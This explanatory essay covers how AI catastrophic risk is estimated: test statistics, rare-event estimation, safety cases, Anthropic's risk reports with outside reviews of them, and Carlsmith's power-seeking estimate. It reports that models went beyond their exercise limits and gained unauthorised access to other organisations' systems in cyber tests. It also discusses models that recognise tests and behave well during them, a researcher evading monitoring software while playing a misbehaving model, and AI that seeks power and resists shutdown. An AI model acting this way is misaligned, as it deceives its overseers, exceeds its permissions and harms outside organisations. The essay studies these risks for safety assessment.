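When the question is whether a particular system is dangerous, which is a fixed fact, a more useful quantity is the chance that a dangerous system would pass the test. Suppose a developer starts with a 10% credence that a system is dangerous, and has a test that catches 90% of dangerous systems and never flags a safe one. Out of 1,000 systems like this, 100 would be dangerous. The test would catch 90 of them, and the other 10 would pass, as would all 900 safe ones. After a pass, the developer's credence that the system is dangerous should be 10/910, or about 1.1%. If the test caught only half of the dangerous systems, 50 would pass, and the credence should be 50/950, or about 5.3%.

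In general, with a prior credence *d* that the system is dangerous and a catch rate *s*,

P(dangerous | pass) = *d*(1 − *s*) / (*d*(1 − *s*) + 1 − *d*).

The number of trials doesn't appear in this formula. Running more of them helps only if it raises the catch rate.

The prior matters as much as the test. Someone who began with a 50% credence that the system was dangerous would still have a 9.1% credence after it passed the 90% test. She and the developer could agree about the test and still disagree about releasing the system. To lower the developer's credence from 10% to 0.1%, a single test would have to catch about 99.1% of dangerous systems.

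Researchers can't measure a test's catch rate on naturally dangerous advanced systems, because nobody has a collection of them. They can instead train models to misbehave on purpose and see whether the test exposes them. By the rule of three, if a test catches all of 30 such planted models, its catch rate is at least about 90%, with the usual 95% confidence. Showing a rate of 99.1% would take about 330 planted models with no misses. These figures hold only for dangerous models that resemble the planted ones. Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers*, an essay on catching and correcting misaligned models, recommends such exercises but calls a success in them "only indirect and contingent positive evidence for safety", because models can be misaligned in so many ways.

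Running many tests can make up for the mediocrity of each one if the tests miss different systems. The table assumes the 10% prior and a 90% catch rate for each test. In the last column, 5% of dangerous systems can get past every test of this type, but each test still catches 90% of dangerous systems overall.

| Tests passed | Credence in danger if the tests miss independently | Credence in danger if 5% of dangerous systems evade them all |
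|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1% | 1.1% |
| 2 | 0.11% | 0.58% |
| 3 | 0.011% | 0.55% |
| 10 | about one in 90 billion | 0.55% |

The values in the last column hardly change after the second test, and no real set of tests could justify the figure of one in 90 billion. Butler and Finelli raised the same problem for aircraft software that runs several separately written versions of a program. They argued that when failure rates are very low, no practical experiment can show that the versions fail independently.

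Anthropic's essay proposes about half a dozen largely independent defences, such as examining a model's internal workings, attacking it with hostile prompts and monitoring it after release. It predicts that no model of roughly human-expert ability could get past all of them at once. This is a much better plan than repeating one test, but the prediction is a judgement about future systems. According to the essay, it will probably become less reliable as models become much better than people at reasoning about AI safety.

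The same essay warns about retraining a model until it passes. If each training run had an independent 10% chance of producing a dangerous system, a model that passed would still have a 1.1% chance of being dangerous, regardless of earlier failures. But a failure is also evidence about the training method. If it raised the developer's estimate for the next model from 10% to 50%, the chance of danger after a pass would be 9.1%. Retraining might also teach the model to pass without removing the danger, which would lower the catch rate. According to the essay, a developer with excellent versions of all the defences it proposes could plausibly go through thousands of rounds of retraining safely, while one with only two or three defences could be in trouble after a handful.

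### Models that recognise a test

A dangerous system that can tell tests from real use, an ability called evaluation awareness, can behave well during tests, which reduces the catch rate. Suppose a test catches 90% of the dangerous systems that don't recognise it and none of those that do. If half of dangerous systems recognise the test, the catch rate falls to 45%, and a pass lowers the probability that a system is dangerous only from 10% to 5.8%. If 90% recognise it, the catch rate falls to 9%, and a pass lowers the probability only to 9.2%.

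Evaluation awareness can also weaken a whole set of tests at once. If there is a 50% chance that a dangerous system would recognise every test in the set, the credence that the system is dangerous can't fall below 5.3%, however many tests the system passes.

The size of the effect is unknown. In 2026, system cards, the safety reports that developers publish with new models, recorded signs of evaluation awareness, such as a model remarking in its written reasoning that a scenario looks like a test. Counting such remarks misses cases where a model notices a test but doesn't write that down. A harmless model may also notice tests, but it has no reason to behave differently when it does. The catch rate depends on how often a *dangerous* model would notice and change its behaviour, and a developer can't measure that directly without a dangerous model to study.

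Realistic tests should help, and real users' conversations probably look less like tests than invented scenarios do. But *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* acknowledges that detecting deceptive or strategic behaviour often depends on the model openly revealing its intent in its reasoning.

### Extrapolating from the worst queries

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, an Anthropic study, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) try to estimate how likely rare failures are without waiting for one to happen. They call a query's chance of producing a harmful behaviour on any one run its elicitation probability. In a large deployment, much of the risk comes from the few queries with the highest elicitation probabilities, so they measure elicitation probabilities on a small sample of queries and forecast the highest one in a larger sample.

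The researchers found that the logarithm of the highest elicitation probability tends to follow a power law in the number of queries. For example, suppose the worst of 100 queries has an elicitation probability of 10⁻⁸ and the worst of 1,000 has one of 10⁻⁶. The exponent has shrunk from 8 to 6, a factor of three quarters. If it shrinks by the same factor with each further tenfold increase in queries, the worst of 10,000 will have a probability of about 10⁻⁴·⁵, or one in 32,000, and the worst of 100,000 about one in 2,400. In practice, the researchers fit a line to the ten highest values in their sample.

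The main experiment used requests for instructions on making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. The researchers used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast how likely the worst query among 10,000 to 90,000 was to produce harmful output. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. The average error was a factor of about 50 (1.7 powers of ten), so some forecasts must have been far off. About a third of the forecasts were too low, which is the more dangerous direction. To save computing, the researchers mostly measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, not of harmful answers in general.

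They also tested for misaligned actions, using multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown and copying the model's own files elsewhere. Here they varied the model's standing instructions and forecast the highest probability of a misaligned choice. The forecasts were off by 0.05 on average, or by 0.14 when no instruction in the small sample had made the misaligned choice the more likely one.

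These results are useful for ordinary misuse, where many people try variations on the same request. The method assumes that the sample and the deployment contain the same kinds of queries, and the experiments extrapolated over at most three orders of magnitude. Angell and colleagues later estimated the chance of any harmful answer, rather than of a single harmful sentence. Using 30% of a set of 7,725 reworded requests, they closely predicted how bad the worst of the rest would be. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) trains agents so that the extrapolated line fits a larger simulated deployment better. But if a model behaves well until it sees one particular signal, the worst queries in a sample without that signal show no trend that would predict the failure.

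### Making rare failures common

Importance sampling estimates how often a rare event happens by making it more common and correcting for the change. Suppose a model gives a harmful answer once in a million tries. Researchers alter a copy to give one about once in ten tries, and weight each harmful answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the copy. If each weight is 0.00001, then 100 harmful answers in 1,000 tries give an estimate of 100 × 0.00001 / 1,000, or one in a million. The estimate is right on average. But if the copy rarely produces one type of harmful answer that the original sometimes gives, most estimates will miss that type and be too low.

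Angell and colleagues first showed that checking a single answer to each request can miss harmful behavior. When Llama-3.1-8B, a small model with publicly available weights, gave only its most likely answer, it responded harmfully to 1.6% of 313 harmful requests. When they sampled 10,000 answers to each request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them. They then used importance sampling, with copies of the models altered by shifting their internal activity away from refusing. This matched the estimates from brute-force sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and could estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000 from 500 samples. An AI judge decided which answers were harmful, so its mistakes carry over into the estimates.

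Researchers can now estimate the probability of much rarer events in small models. In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) retrained a copy of the model to make the event more likely while keeping it close to the original. They tested more than 300 artificial events, some as rare as one in a billion, whose probabilities they could check independently. For events rarer than one in 10 million in the small model GPT-2, 95% of repeated estimates typically fell within a factor of about 16 of the true probability. An estimate of one in 100 million could therefore mean anything from about one in 6 million to one in 1.6 billion. These estimates are crude, but ordinary sampling would usually have found no examples of the event at all. The largest model they tested had about 2.6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), which is tiny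 by current standards.

### Estimating a failure nobody can find

The Alignment Research Center, a theoretical research group, wants to estimate the chance of catastrophic behaviour without having to find an input that causes it. Its *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* explains why this could help with deceptive systems. A model that pretends to be harmless will probably sometimes confuse tests with real opportunities to cause harm. Even if it gives itself away in only one test in a trillion, its chance of catastrophic behaviour is much higher than a harmless model's, because a harmless model will almost never carry out an elaborate catastrophic plan by accident. A rough estimate might therefore be enough to tell the two apart.

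The method would estimate the probability of a rare failure from the model's internal structure. Suppose a catastrophic action requires 20 internal features to be active together, and each is active 1% of the time. If the features are independent, the probability is 0.01²⁰, or 10⁻⁴⁰, which is too small to measure by sampling. If they tend to be active together, the true probability could be vastly higher, so the method has to detect such correlations.

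*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) reported the Center's first measurements. Wu and Hilton gave very small language models random text and tried to estimate how often a particular word or word fragment would be the model's top choice for what comes next. They used about 4.3 billion samples to establish the true probabilities, which were between one in a billion and one in 100,000, but let each estimation method run the model only about 65,000 times. Importance sampling, which here meant searching for inputs that produced the rare output, did best. A method that extrapolated from the model's internal activity came second, ahead of ordinary sampling.

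Wu and Hilton still favour methods that estimate the probability of a failure without searching for inputs that cause it, because some failures are practically impossible to find. For example, a model could give a harmful response only when a cryptographic hash function, which scrambles its input, produces a particular output. Nobody can work backwards from that output to find the input that triggers the response, but anyone can estimate the chance of the output by treating the function as random.

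Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, reused the 2024 benchmark and found that the search methods often returned zero for the rarest outputs, while the original extrapolation method tended to overestimate. Their own method was less biased, but its errors varied more from one output to another. They argue that someone checking for catastrophic risk may reasonably prefer the method that tends to overestimate, and they state that their own method does not certify safety. The benchmark's "true" values are also unreliable for one-in-a-billion outputs, because 4.3 billion samples contain only about four examples.

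In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) at the Center calculated how a spread of inputs changes through each layer of a simple network, without running any samples. Using about as much computation as 5,695 samples would need, their method estimated the probability of events around one in 570,000 with an error below 30%. With that much computation, sampling is worse than guessing zero for such rare events. However, the networks were untrained, with random weights, and dangerous goals would come from training.

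A working method would still need a formal definition of catastrophe and a range of inputs that includes the dangerous ones. The Alignment Research Center gives the example of a model that causes harm only when it receives a particular input, such as the solution to a cryptographic puzzle that it predicts people will eventually solve. If the testers cannot produce that solution, their estimate may leave out the only dangerous input. The Center hopes to build estimators that have as much information about future inputs as the model does, but it has not yet shown how to do this for a trained model.

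## How safety cases and developers' risk reports reach a verdict

Tests alone can't show that an advanced AI system is safe enough to release, so developers combine them with other evidence, such as how they trained the system and what would stop it if it misbehaved. A safety case is a structured written argument, based on this evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the formal method to the British nuclear industry in 1965. Carmakers, aerospace companies and healthcare organisations have since adopted it, and interest among AI developers has grown quickly since 2024.

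### From evidence to a top claim

A safety case breaks a top claim into smaller and smaller claims until evidence can support each one directly. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) uses a published template about criminals who might use an AI system for hacking. Its top claim is that deploying the system "does not pose unacceptable cyber risk". Two sub-claims support this. The first is that the system would not make attackers better at conventional cyberattacks, even without safeguards, and the second is that it poses no risk of new kinds of attack. To support the first, a developer might show that the model fails a set of hacking tasks and argue that real attacks are at least as hard.

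In an inability argument like this one, the developer argues that the system is too weak to cause the harm. If the system is strong enough, the developer must instead argue that safeguards would stop the harm (a control argument) or that the system would not attempt it (a trustworthiness argument).

A defeater is a specific doubt that, if true, would undermine a step in the argument. In the hacking example, the testers might have used the model clumsily, and a skilled criminal could get much better results from it. Low test scores would not then show that the model is weak. The developer can investigate and refute the defeater, change the system, or leave the doubt in the case for the decision-maker to see. Barrett and colleagues want people outside the company to look for defeaters, because developers have blind spots about their own systems. They suggest ranking defeaters by how much each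 would lower confidence, whether it would break the logic of the argument, how likely it is to hold up, and how much work it would take to resolve.

A safety case can involve two probabilities. One is part of the claim, as in "the chance of a cyberattack causing more than $1 billion of damage this year is at most 1%". The other is the confidence that the argument for the claim is sound. Barrett and colleagues compare this confidence to a weather forecaster's record. If her forecasts of a sunny day are wrong one time in 20, people can be 95% confident in the next one, and the 95% describes her forecasting rather than the weather.

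A decision-maker needs to know both the risk a developer's argument allows for and how likely the argument is to be right. If a developer is 95% confident in an argument that the risk is at most 1%, and the risk would be 20% if the argument failed, the argument-error formula gives an overall risk of at most 0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 20%, or about 2%. Developers can also trade one probability against the other. For example, a claim that the risk is at most 1% may deserve more confidence than a claim that there is no risk at all, which is simple but hard to defend.

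In some industries, standards set how much checking each level of risk requires, so engineers can support a claim about risk by showing that they followed the standard. Barrett and colleagues cite such standards for car electronics and aircraft software. Frontier AI has none, so each developer must decide how much checking is enough.

### Why seven parts need 99.3% each

Barrett and colleagues used Assurance 2.0, a method developed by Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, to see how doubts about the parts of an argument add up. They applied it to a small, seven-component fragment of the cyber-misuse case in which every component had to hold. To be 95% confident in the fragment's claim, they needed to be about 99.3% confident in each component.

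They combined the confidences in two ways. The product rule multiplies them, which is correct if the components fail independently. With seven components at 99.3% each, it gives 0.993^7, or about 95.2%. The sum-of-doubts rule adds the seven doubts of 0.7% to get 4.9%, so the overall confidence is at least 95.1%. This rule doesn't need independence, because the chance that at least one component is wrong can never exceed the sum of their separate chances.

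The two rules give nearly the same result when the doubts are small, but the difference grows as the doubts do. If one hidden mistake would make all seven components fail, overall confidence could be as high as confidence in a single component.

| Confidence in each of seven components | Sum of doubts (the lowest possible) | Product (independent doubts) | All doubts coincide (the highest possible) |
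|---|---|---|---|
| 99.3% | 95.1% | 95.2% | 99.3% |
| 95% | 65% | 70% | 95% |
| 90% | 30% | 48% | 90% |

These figures measure confidence in the whole argument, not the chance that the system is safe. With 90% confidence in each of seven independent components, there is a 52% chance that at least one is wrong, but the system may still be harmless.

The confidence needed in each component rises with the number of components and with the overall target. By the sum-of-doubts rule, an argument with 100 components would need 99.95% confidence in each to guarantee 95% overall, and one with seven would need about 99.986% in each to guarantee 99.9%. Barrett and colleagues think it would be very hard to justify even 99.3% for a component that involves a judgement about the future. They leave open whether any practical method could provide enough confidence for the most serious harms. They still recommend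 trying to assign the numbers, because doing so shows a developer which doubts matter most.

Each component needs a probability. To produce these, Barrett and colleagues propose a version of the Delphi method, in which experts give estimates in anonymous rounds and see the group's reasoning before they revise. In their version, language models replace all the experts. Outsiders can then rerun the procedure and read the reasoning behind each estimate, which they can't easily do with a developer's private judgement. But rerunning the procedure can repeat the same error. Language models are trained on much of the same text and may share mistakes, so agreement among them is weaker evidence than agreement among people with different training and experience. It would be weaker still if the panel included a model closely related to the system under assessment.

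Separate lines of argument could make the 95% target much easier to reach. Suppose a developer has two arguments for the same claim, each sufficient by itself. If they fail independently, each needs only about 78% confidence to give 95% overall, since 1 − 0.22² is about 0.95. If each argument has seven independent components, each component needs about 96.5% rather than 99.3%. With three such arguments, each component needs only about 94%. As before, a shared assumption limits the gain. If both arguments rest on an assumption that the developer is only 85% confident in, together they can't justify more than 85% confidence in the claim.

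### Objections from safety engineers

Feakins and colleagues, who work on safety engineering at the University of York, argue that safety cases for AI alignment follow little of the practice that the term refers to in other industries. Engineers in those industries start a safety case when they start the design and keep revising it until the system goes out of service. AI safety cases mostly concern the decision to deploy, after training is over, and developers tend to argue that the system is safe because they looked for problems and didn't find any. The researchers point out that an aircraft engine is safe because of decisions engineers made throughout its design, and that firing birds at it is only one check among many.

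They also find gaps in the arguments themselves. In the template that Barrett and colleagues used, the claim that the system poses no risk of new kinds of attack rests directly on evidence, with no argument for why that evidence is enough. Anyone who assigned a probability to that step would be judging reasoning that nobody has written down.

The complaint about relying on an unsuccessful search for problems is justified, because such a search, like a passed test, is weak evidence of safety if it would often miss real problems. The comparison with engines is less helpful, because engineers know which design choices keep a turbine blade from breaking, but nobody knows which training choices reliably give an AI system sound goals. A record of those training choices would still be useful because it could show, for example, whether a developer had trained the model on material that resembled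 the safety tests.

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, has a more basic objection. He thinks developers should concentrate on collecting evidence, and that building a case for safety makes their reasoning worse. Feakins and colleagues answer that a proper safety case is a way of collecting evidence about risks throughout development. They accept that people can misuse the method. Engineers call the result "paper safety", a document that only rubber-stamps a decision already made.

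### How one developer's verdict changed

Anthropic has published a series of reports that resemble safety cases and end in a verdict. Its policy required a written case about misalignment once a model crossed a certain threshold for automating AI research. Anthropic (2026) judged in February that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, but added that ruling out a crossing was becoming harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". Because of this difficulty, the company had committed to writing such reports for its stronger models whether or not they crossed the threshold.

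The series began with *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, in which Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) estimated the risk of "misaligned autonomous actions that substantially contribute to later catastrophic outcomes". This is broader than the risk that a model causes a catastrophe by itself. Anthropic published its *Sabotage Risk Report* on Opus 4.6 in February 2026 and an update for a model called Mythos Preview in April. Its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covers the company's models as of 15 July.

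| Date | Main models | Grade for risk from misaligned actions |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | Very low but not negligible |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Very low but not negligible |
| April 2026 | Mythos Preview | Very low, but higher than for earlier models |
| August 2026 | Mythos 5 and the unreleased "Model 2" | Low |

The rows cover different models, and Anthropic changed the category from "sabotage" in February to "misalignment in high-stakes settings" in August. A change in the grade could therefore come from a more dangerous model, new evidence about models in general, or more cautious authors.

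In August, Anthropic raised the grade mainly out of caution. The UK's AI Security Institute had been testing Mythos 5's hacking ability with its cyber safeguards off and internet access deliberately left on. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the limits of the exercise in nine of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organisations. Anthropic had not yet seen the transcripts when it finished the August report. It judged that its arguments probably still supported "very low", but raised the grade because its overall uncertainty had grown. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post about the cybersecurity parts of the report, describes the increase as precautionary and says the company's formal reasoning did not require it.

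The increase makes sense as an allowance for error in the argument. Suppose the risk is 0.01% if the argument is right and 5% if it is wrong. If surprising behaviour raises the chance that the argument is wrong from 1% to 5%, the total risk rises from about 0.06% to about 0.26%.

### The argument behind the August grade

Anthropic divides misalignment into three kinds. Misalignment is *known* if the company has reason to think it exists. Unknown misalignment is *pervasive* if it would appear across a broad range of situations, so that training or testing should expose it, and *context-dependent* if it would appear only in conditions narrow enough for testers to miss. For each kind, the risk is

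probability that it exists × expected harm if it exists × fraction of the harm not mitigated,

and the total is the sum over the three kinds. Anthropic considers eight routes to catastrophe, ranging from half-hearted work on safety research to interference in the decisions of governments. It argues separately that these routes are sufficient, and that the risk from misalignment that somebody creates on purpose is low.

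Anthropic grades most of the factors in words. Known misalignment certainly exists, since its models have misbehaved, but the company puts the expected harm at "low" and thinks safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe. It considers unknown pervasive misalignment "very unlikely", but thinks it only "somewhat likely" that safeguards would work against it. It also puts the expected harm from unknown context-dependent misalignment at "low", though with less confidence, and expects safeguards to work.

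The table gives these grades invented numbers. "Harm" means the chance of a catastrophe if no safeguard worked. The last column shows how the numbers might change if models were much better at hiding misbehaviour than Anthropic believes.

| Kind of misalignment | If models can't hide it well | If models can hide it well |
|---|---|---|
| Known | 100% × 0.1% × 20% = 0.02% | 100% × 0.1% × 50% = 0.05% |
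| Unknown, pervasive | 1% × 30% × 50% = 0.15% | 10% × 30% × 90% = 2.7% |
| Unknown, context-dependent | 10% × 1% × 20% = 0.02% | 20% × 5% × 80% = 0.8% |
| Total | 0.19% | 3.55% |

Because the two columns differ, much depends on Anthropic's Claim 1, that its models are unlikely to have "strong covert capabilities". These are abilities to deliberately undermine the mechanisms the company uses to check and limit what its models do. If models lack them, serious misalignment should leave signs, so the absence of signs in earlier models, pre-release assessments and everyday use is good evidence that the models are not seriously misaligned. The company's expectation that it would catch problems in time also depends on this claim. Anthropic acknowledges that it may have underestimated these capabilities, and that many of its other claims would fail if Claim 1 were false.

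With the invented numbers, a 10% chance that Claim 1 is false would give a total risk of 0.9 × 0.19% + 0.1 × 3.55%, or about 0.53%. Two thirds of that comes from the case where the claim is false, so evidence about Claim 1 would be the most valuable. Further work on the numbers in the middle column would hardly change the total.

Anthropic supports Claim 1 with tests in which its models do badly at reasoning or acting without leaving visible signs. These results could mislead if the models recognised the tests and held back. A researcher from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, also spent weeks inside Anthropic testing the software that monitors the company's AI agents. The researcher played the part of a misbehaving model and got past the software with modest effort. But the software would have caught the attempt almost at once if it had also been able to read the researcher's notes,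 and METR (2026) concludes that current models would find it very hard to get past the software. This finding is reassuring about the safeguards only if a model has to do its planning where the software can read it. That condition is close to what Claim 1 asserts, so the finding does not independently support the claim.

### What outside reviewers concluded

METR has reviewed several of Anthropic's reports, including their sections on the danger that AI will take over research and development and make technology advance too fast for society to manage. The February 2026 report rated the catastrophic risk from this as very low. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* found that the report did not adequately support that conclusion and that there were significant problems with the rigour of its argument. The risk may still have been very low, but a developer is likely to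 use the same form of argument for its next, stronger model, when the risk may no longer be very low.

METR had much more access to Anthropic's private data when it reviewed the August report's section on the same subject. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low. But it thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold, a doubling of the pace of AI progress caused by AI itself. Anthropic believed that AI had sped up the company's progress by less than that.

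METR's review of the August misalignment section was smaller. For their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from the company's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part, but did neither. After it commented, the reviewers made small changes to wording and method but kept all their conclusions. A right of veto still generally weakens published reviews as evidence, because the public would not see the ones a company blocked. For the November review, Anthropic could redact only non-public information, and METR could disclose whether Anthropic had done so. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, researchers at the governance think tank GovAI welcome the risk reports for increasing transparency but note that the reports still rely largely on the company's own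 account.

Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) is the most detailed public criticism of the August argument. He welcomes the company's report and thinks Claim 1 is probably true for now. He also accepts the division into three kinds and three factors, but calls it an accounting identity, which is true by definition and doesn't help anyone measure the factors. He says he came away slightly less confident that the risk is low, because he had expected the company to have stronger arguments.

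Claim 6 is that safeguards are "somewhat likely" to work against unknown pervasive misalignment, and his objection to it is convincing. If misalignment were pervasive and still unknown, the company's detection methods would have failed, and safeguards that depend on those methods would probably fail too. In the invented numbers above, raising the share of harm not mitigated in that row alone from 50% to 90% would increase the total from 0.19% to 0.31%.

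Mowshowitz also doubts that eight routes to catastrophe are enough. The company chose the eight and then worked out an answer to each, so its success in answering them is little evidence about routes it hasn't thought of. He would give the exercise more weight if the routes were a fair sample of possible dangers that nobody had prepared for. The definition of misalignment also leaves out honest mistakes and careless work. Mowshowitz argues that an AI pursuing its own ends could do great damage incidentally, and thinks most of the damage in a 2026 series of failures at OpenAI was of this type.

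He also doubts that Anthropic would notice serious misbehaviour. His example is a set of cybersecurity tests in which Claude models were told they were in a simulation but had real internet access because of a configuration mistake. The models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems, and the company found out only when it reviewed old records. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the first scan, of roughly 141,000 transcripts, found three incidents but missed some tests with internet access. In August the company found a fourth incident, from January. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

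The episode supports Mowshowitz's point about the past. An incident went unnoticed for seven months, so "we have seen no signs" was weaker evidence during that time than it appeared. But the episode doesn't show that the models can hide what they do, and finding no further incidents in the larger search is stronger evidence than the earlier absence of signs.

Anthropic changed another verdict after finding that it had rested on a mistaken assumption. From May 2025 to April 2026, filters that should have blocked help with biological weapons did not run for the outside contractors who rate the models' answers. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* calls this the most serious matter in the August report. Anthropic reviewed the transcripts it had kept and found no evidence of worrying misuse, but still raised its February grade for part of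 the chemical and biological risk from "very low" to "low". The February assessment had a defeater that nobody had thought to check, and further analysis of the models would not have revealed it.

### What "low" means

On its policy page, Anthropic describes its risk reports as documents that "quantify risk", but the reports give their verdicts on misalignment in words rather than numbers. Mowshowitz complains that no strict definition separates "very low" from "low" or "medium". In June 2026, the summary of the safety report for Mythos 5 gave the alignment risk as "low" while the main text gave it as "very low", and Anthropic (2026) corrected the summary.

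Other institutions have dealt with this by defining their terms. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, for instance, uses "very unlikely" for probabilities of up to 10% and "exceptionally unlikely" for probabilities of up to 1%. On that scale, a "very unlikely" catastrophe could have a 9% chance, which most people would consider a very large risk.

Verbal estimates also make it hard to check how the parts of an argument combine. Anthropic argues that it would probably stop certain harms because a misaligned model would have to try many times, many of those attempts would happen where the company is watching, the company would notice at least one, and it could then act in time. If each of these four steps has a 90% chance of holding given the ones before it, the whole argument has about a 66% chance of holding. At 80% each, the chance is 41%. A report could call every step "likely"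 in both cases, even though the conclusion is likely only in the first.

Elsewhere, combining verbal estimates helps the company's case. It gives four reasons to doubt that unknown pervasive misalignment exists. It says each reason alone makes such misalignment only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely", but together they make it "very unlikely". If someone starts at even odds, two of the reasons might each lower her estimate to 20% if taken alone, and the other two might each lower it to 40%. If all four are independent, the odds multiply to (1/4)² × (2/3)², or 1 to 36, which is a probability of about 2.7%. If the four reasons largely repeat one another, her estimate should stay near 20%. At least one of them, the good record of earlier models, depends directly on Claim 1, so the right figure is probably in between.

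Anthropic rates the risk from deliberately created misalignment as "low" and includes it in its total risk. Mowshowitz points out that the total then can't be lower than "low", which makes it hard to see how the company's arguments could still have supported a total of "very low".

Using words such as "low" can be defended on the grounds that nobody has a good basis for a precise number, and a figure such as 0.2% would look more certain than it is. In its section on automated research, Anthropic admits that its staff have no consensus on a specific likelihood. Barrett and colleagues had difficulties with a fragment of seven components, which suggests that the problem is real. But a developer could publish a range, such as "between one in 10,000 and one in 100", and give the main reasons for its width. The range would express as much uncertainty as "low", and readers could see whether it changed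 in the next report.

OpenAI and Google DeepMind have used labels to describe what a model could do, while Anthropic's "low" describes how likely a catastrophe is after taking safeguards into account. In its 2025 framework, OpenAI classified a model's dangerous capabilities as "High" or "Critical" when they crossed set thresholds, and an internal group then reviewed whether the safeguards were sufficient. Google DeepMind's 2025 framework defined "critical capability levels" and called for a safety case when a model reached one. The same model could have "High" capabilities and pose a "low" risk, so a reader can't rank the companies by comparing these labels.

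Assessing several companies on the same question avoids some of this confusion. In early 2026, METR ran a pilot assessment with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI of the risk that AI agents might start running without their developer's knowledge or permission. URIBurner's *AI Safety Assessment* (2026), a machine-made summary of the results, says METR found that agents at the time plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small operations of this kind, but not to make them hard to shut down. This finding describes what could happen and gives no probability, but later evidence could disprove it more easily than it could disprove a grade of "low".

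Mowshowitz is inclined to rate the risk from misalignment as "medium", though he agrees with Anthropic that a near-term catastrophe is unlikely. He may put the risk several times higher than Anthropic does, or they may have nearly the same probability in mind and draw the line between "low" and "medium" in different places.

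## Estimating the risk by breaking it into steps

Grades such as "low" cover the models a developer already has. Nobody can test the systems of 2040 or 2070, so people who want a figure for the longer run often split the catastrophe into stages. They give each stage a probability conditional on the earlier ones, and then multiply. For three stages,

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B|A) × P(C|A and B).

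The rule is exact even when the stages aren't independent, because each probability already takes the earlier stages into account. Safety cases use similar arithmetic, but to combine confidence in the parts of an argument rather than the chances of events. People break the risk into stages in the hope that they can judge each stage better than the whole.

### Carlsmith's six steps

Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, estimated the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2070 from AI systems that seek power their makers never meant them to have. As before, "existential catastrophe" covers the loss of most of humanity's potential as well as extinction. He considers systems that beat the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as scientific research or military strategy, and that make plans and understand how power would affect those plans. Most goals are easier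 to reach with more power, so a capable planner with a flawed goal has a reason to take power and to resist anyone who tries to stop it.

The table shows Carlsmith's probability for each of the six steps, assuming the steps above it have happened. It also shows the answers of a group of superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts, mostly about geopolitics. Their answers come from Carlsmith's *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*.

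| By 2070 | Carlsmith, 2021 | Running product | Superforecasters, 2023 | Running product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Such systems become possible and affordable to build | 65% | 65% | 80% | 80% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% | 90% | 72% |
| 3. Safe ones are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% | 58% | 42% |
| 4. Some deployed systems seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% | 25% | 10% |
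| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% | 5% | 0.5% |
| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% | 40% | 0.2% |

Carlsmith thought it would be very hard to build a system that never seeks power in any situation. But he gave step 3 only 40%, because a system has to behave well only in the situations it encounters, and developers can control some of those. At step 4 he expected smaller accidents to give people some warning. At step 5 he pointed out that a trillion dollars in damage is only about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, which is far less harm than humans losing control.

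In May 2022 he raised his total to above 10%, apparently without publishing new figures for the steps. Greater certainty that such systems are coming can't explain the whole increase, because setting steps 1 and 2 to 100% gives only 9.9%. He must have raised a later step or given more weight to routes outside the chain. He asks readers to treat the numbers as tentative. When he tried low and high values for the steps, the total ranged from about 1% to about 40%, and his central figure varied between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and what he had been thinking about.

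### How reviewers filled in the steps

Twelve people reviewed the report and gave their own probabilities, with totals ranging from about one in five million to more than 77%. A few moderate differences on individual steps can produce a large gap in the total. One reviewer, Leopold Aschenbrenner, gave the same probabilities as Carlsmith for steps 2, 3 and 4, but he put step 1 at 25%, step 5 at 20% and step 6 at 50%. His total was 0.5%, a tenth of Carlsmith's.

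The highest total came from *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* (Soares, 2021), which used a three-step version from Carlsmith's appendix. Soares gave an 85% chance that such systems become feasible by 2070, a 95% chance that safe ones are then much harder to build, and a 95% chance that unsafe ones then cause an existential catastrophe. The product is 77%, which he thinks is somewhat too low. Carlsmith's figures for the same three steps were 65%, 35% and 20%.

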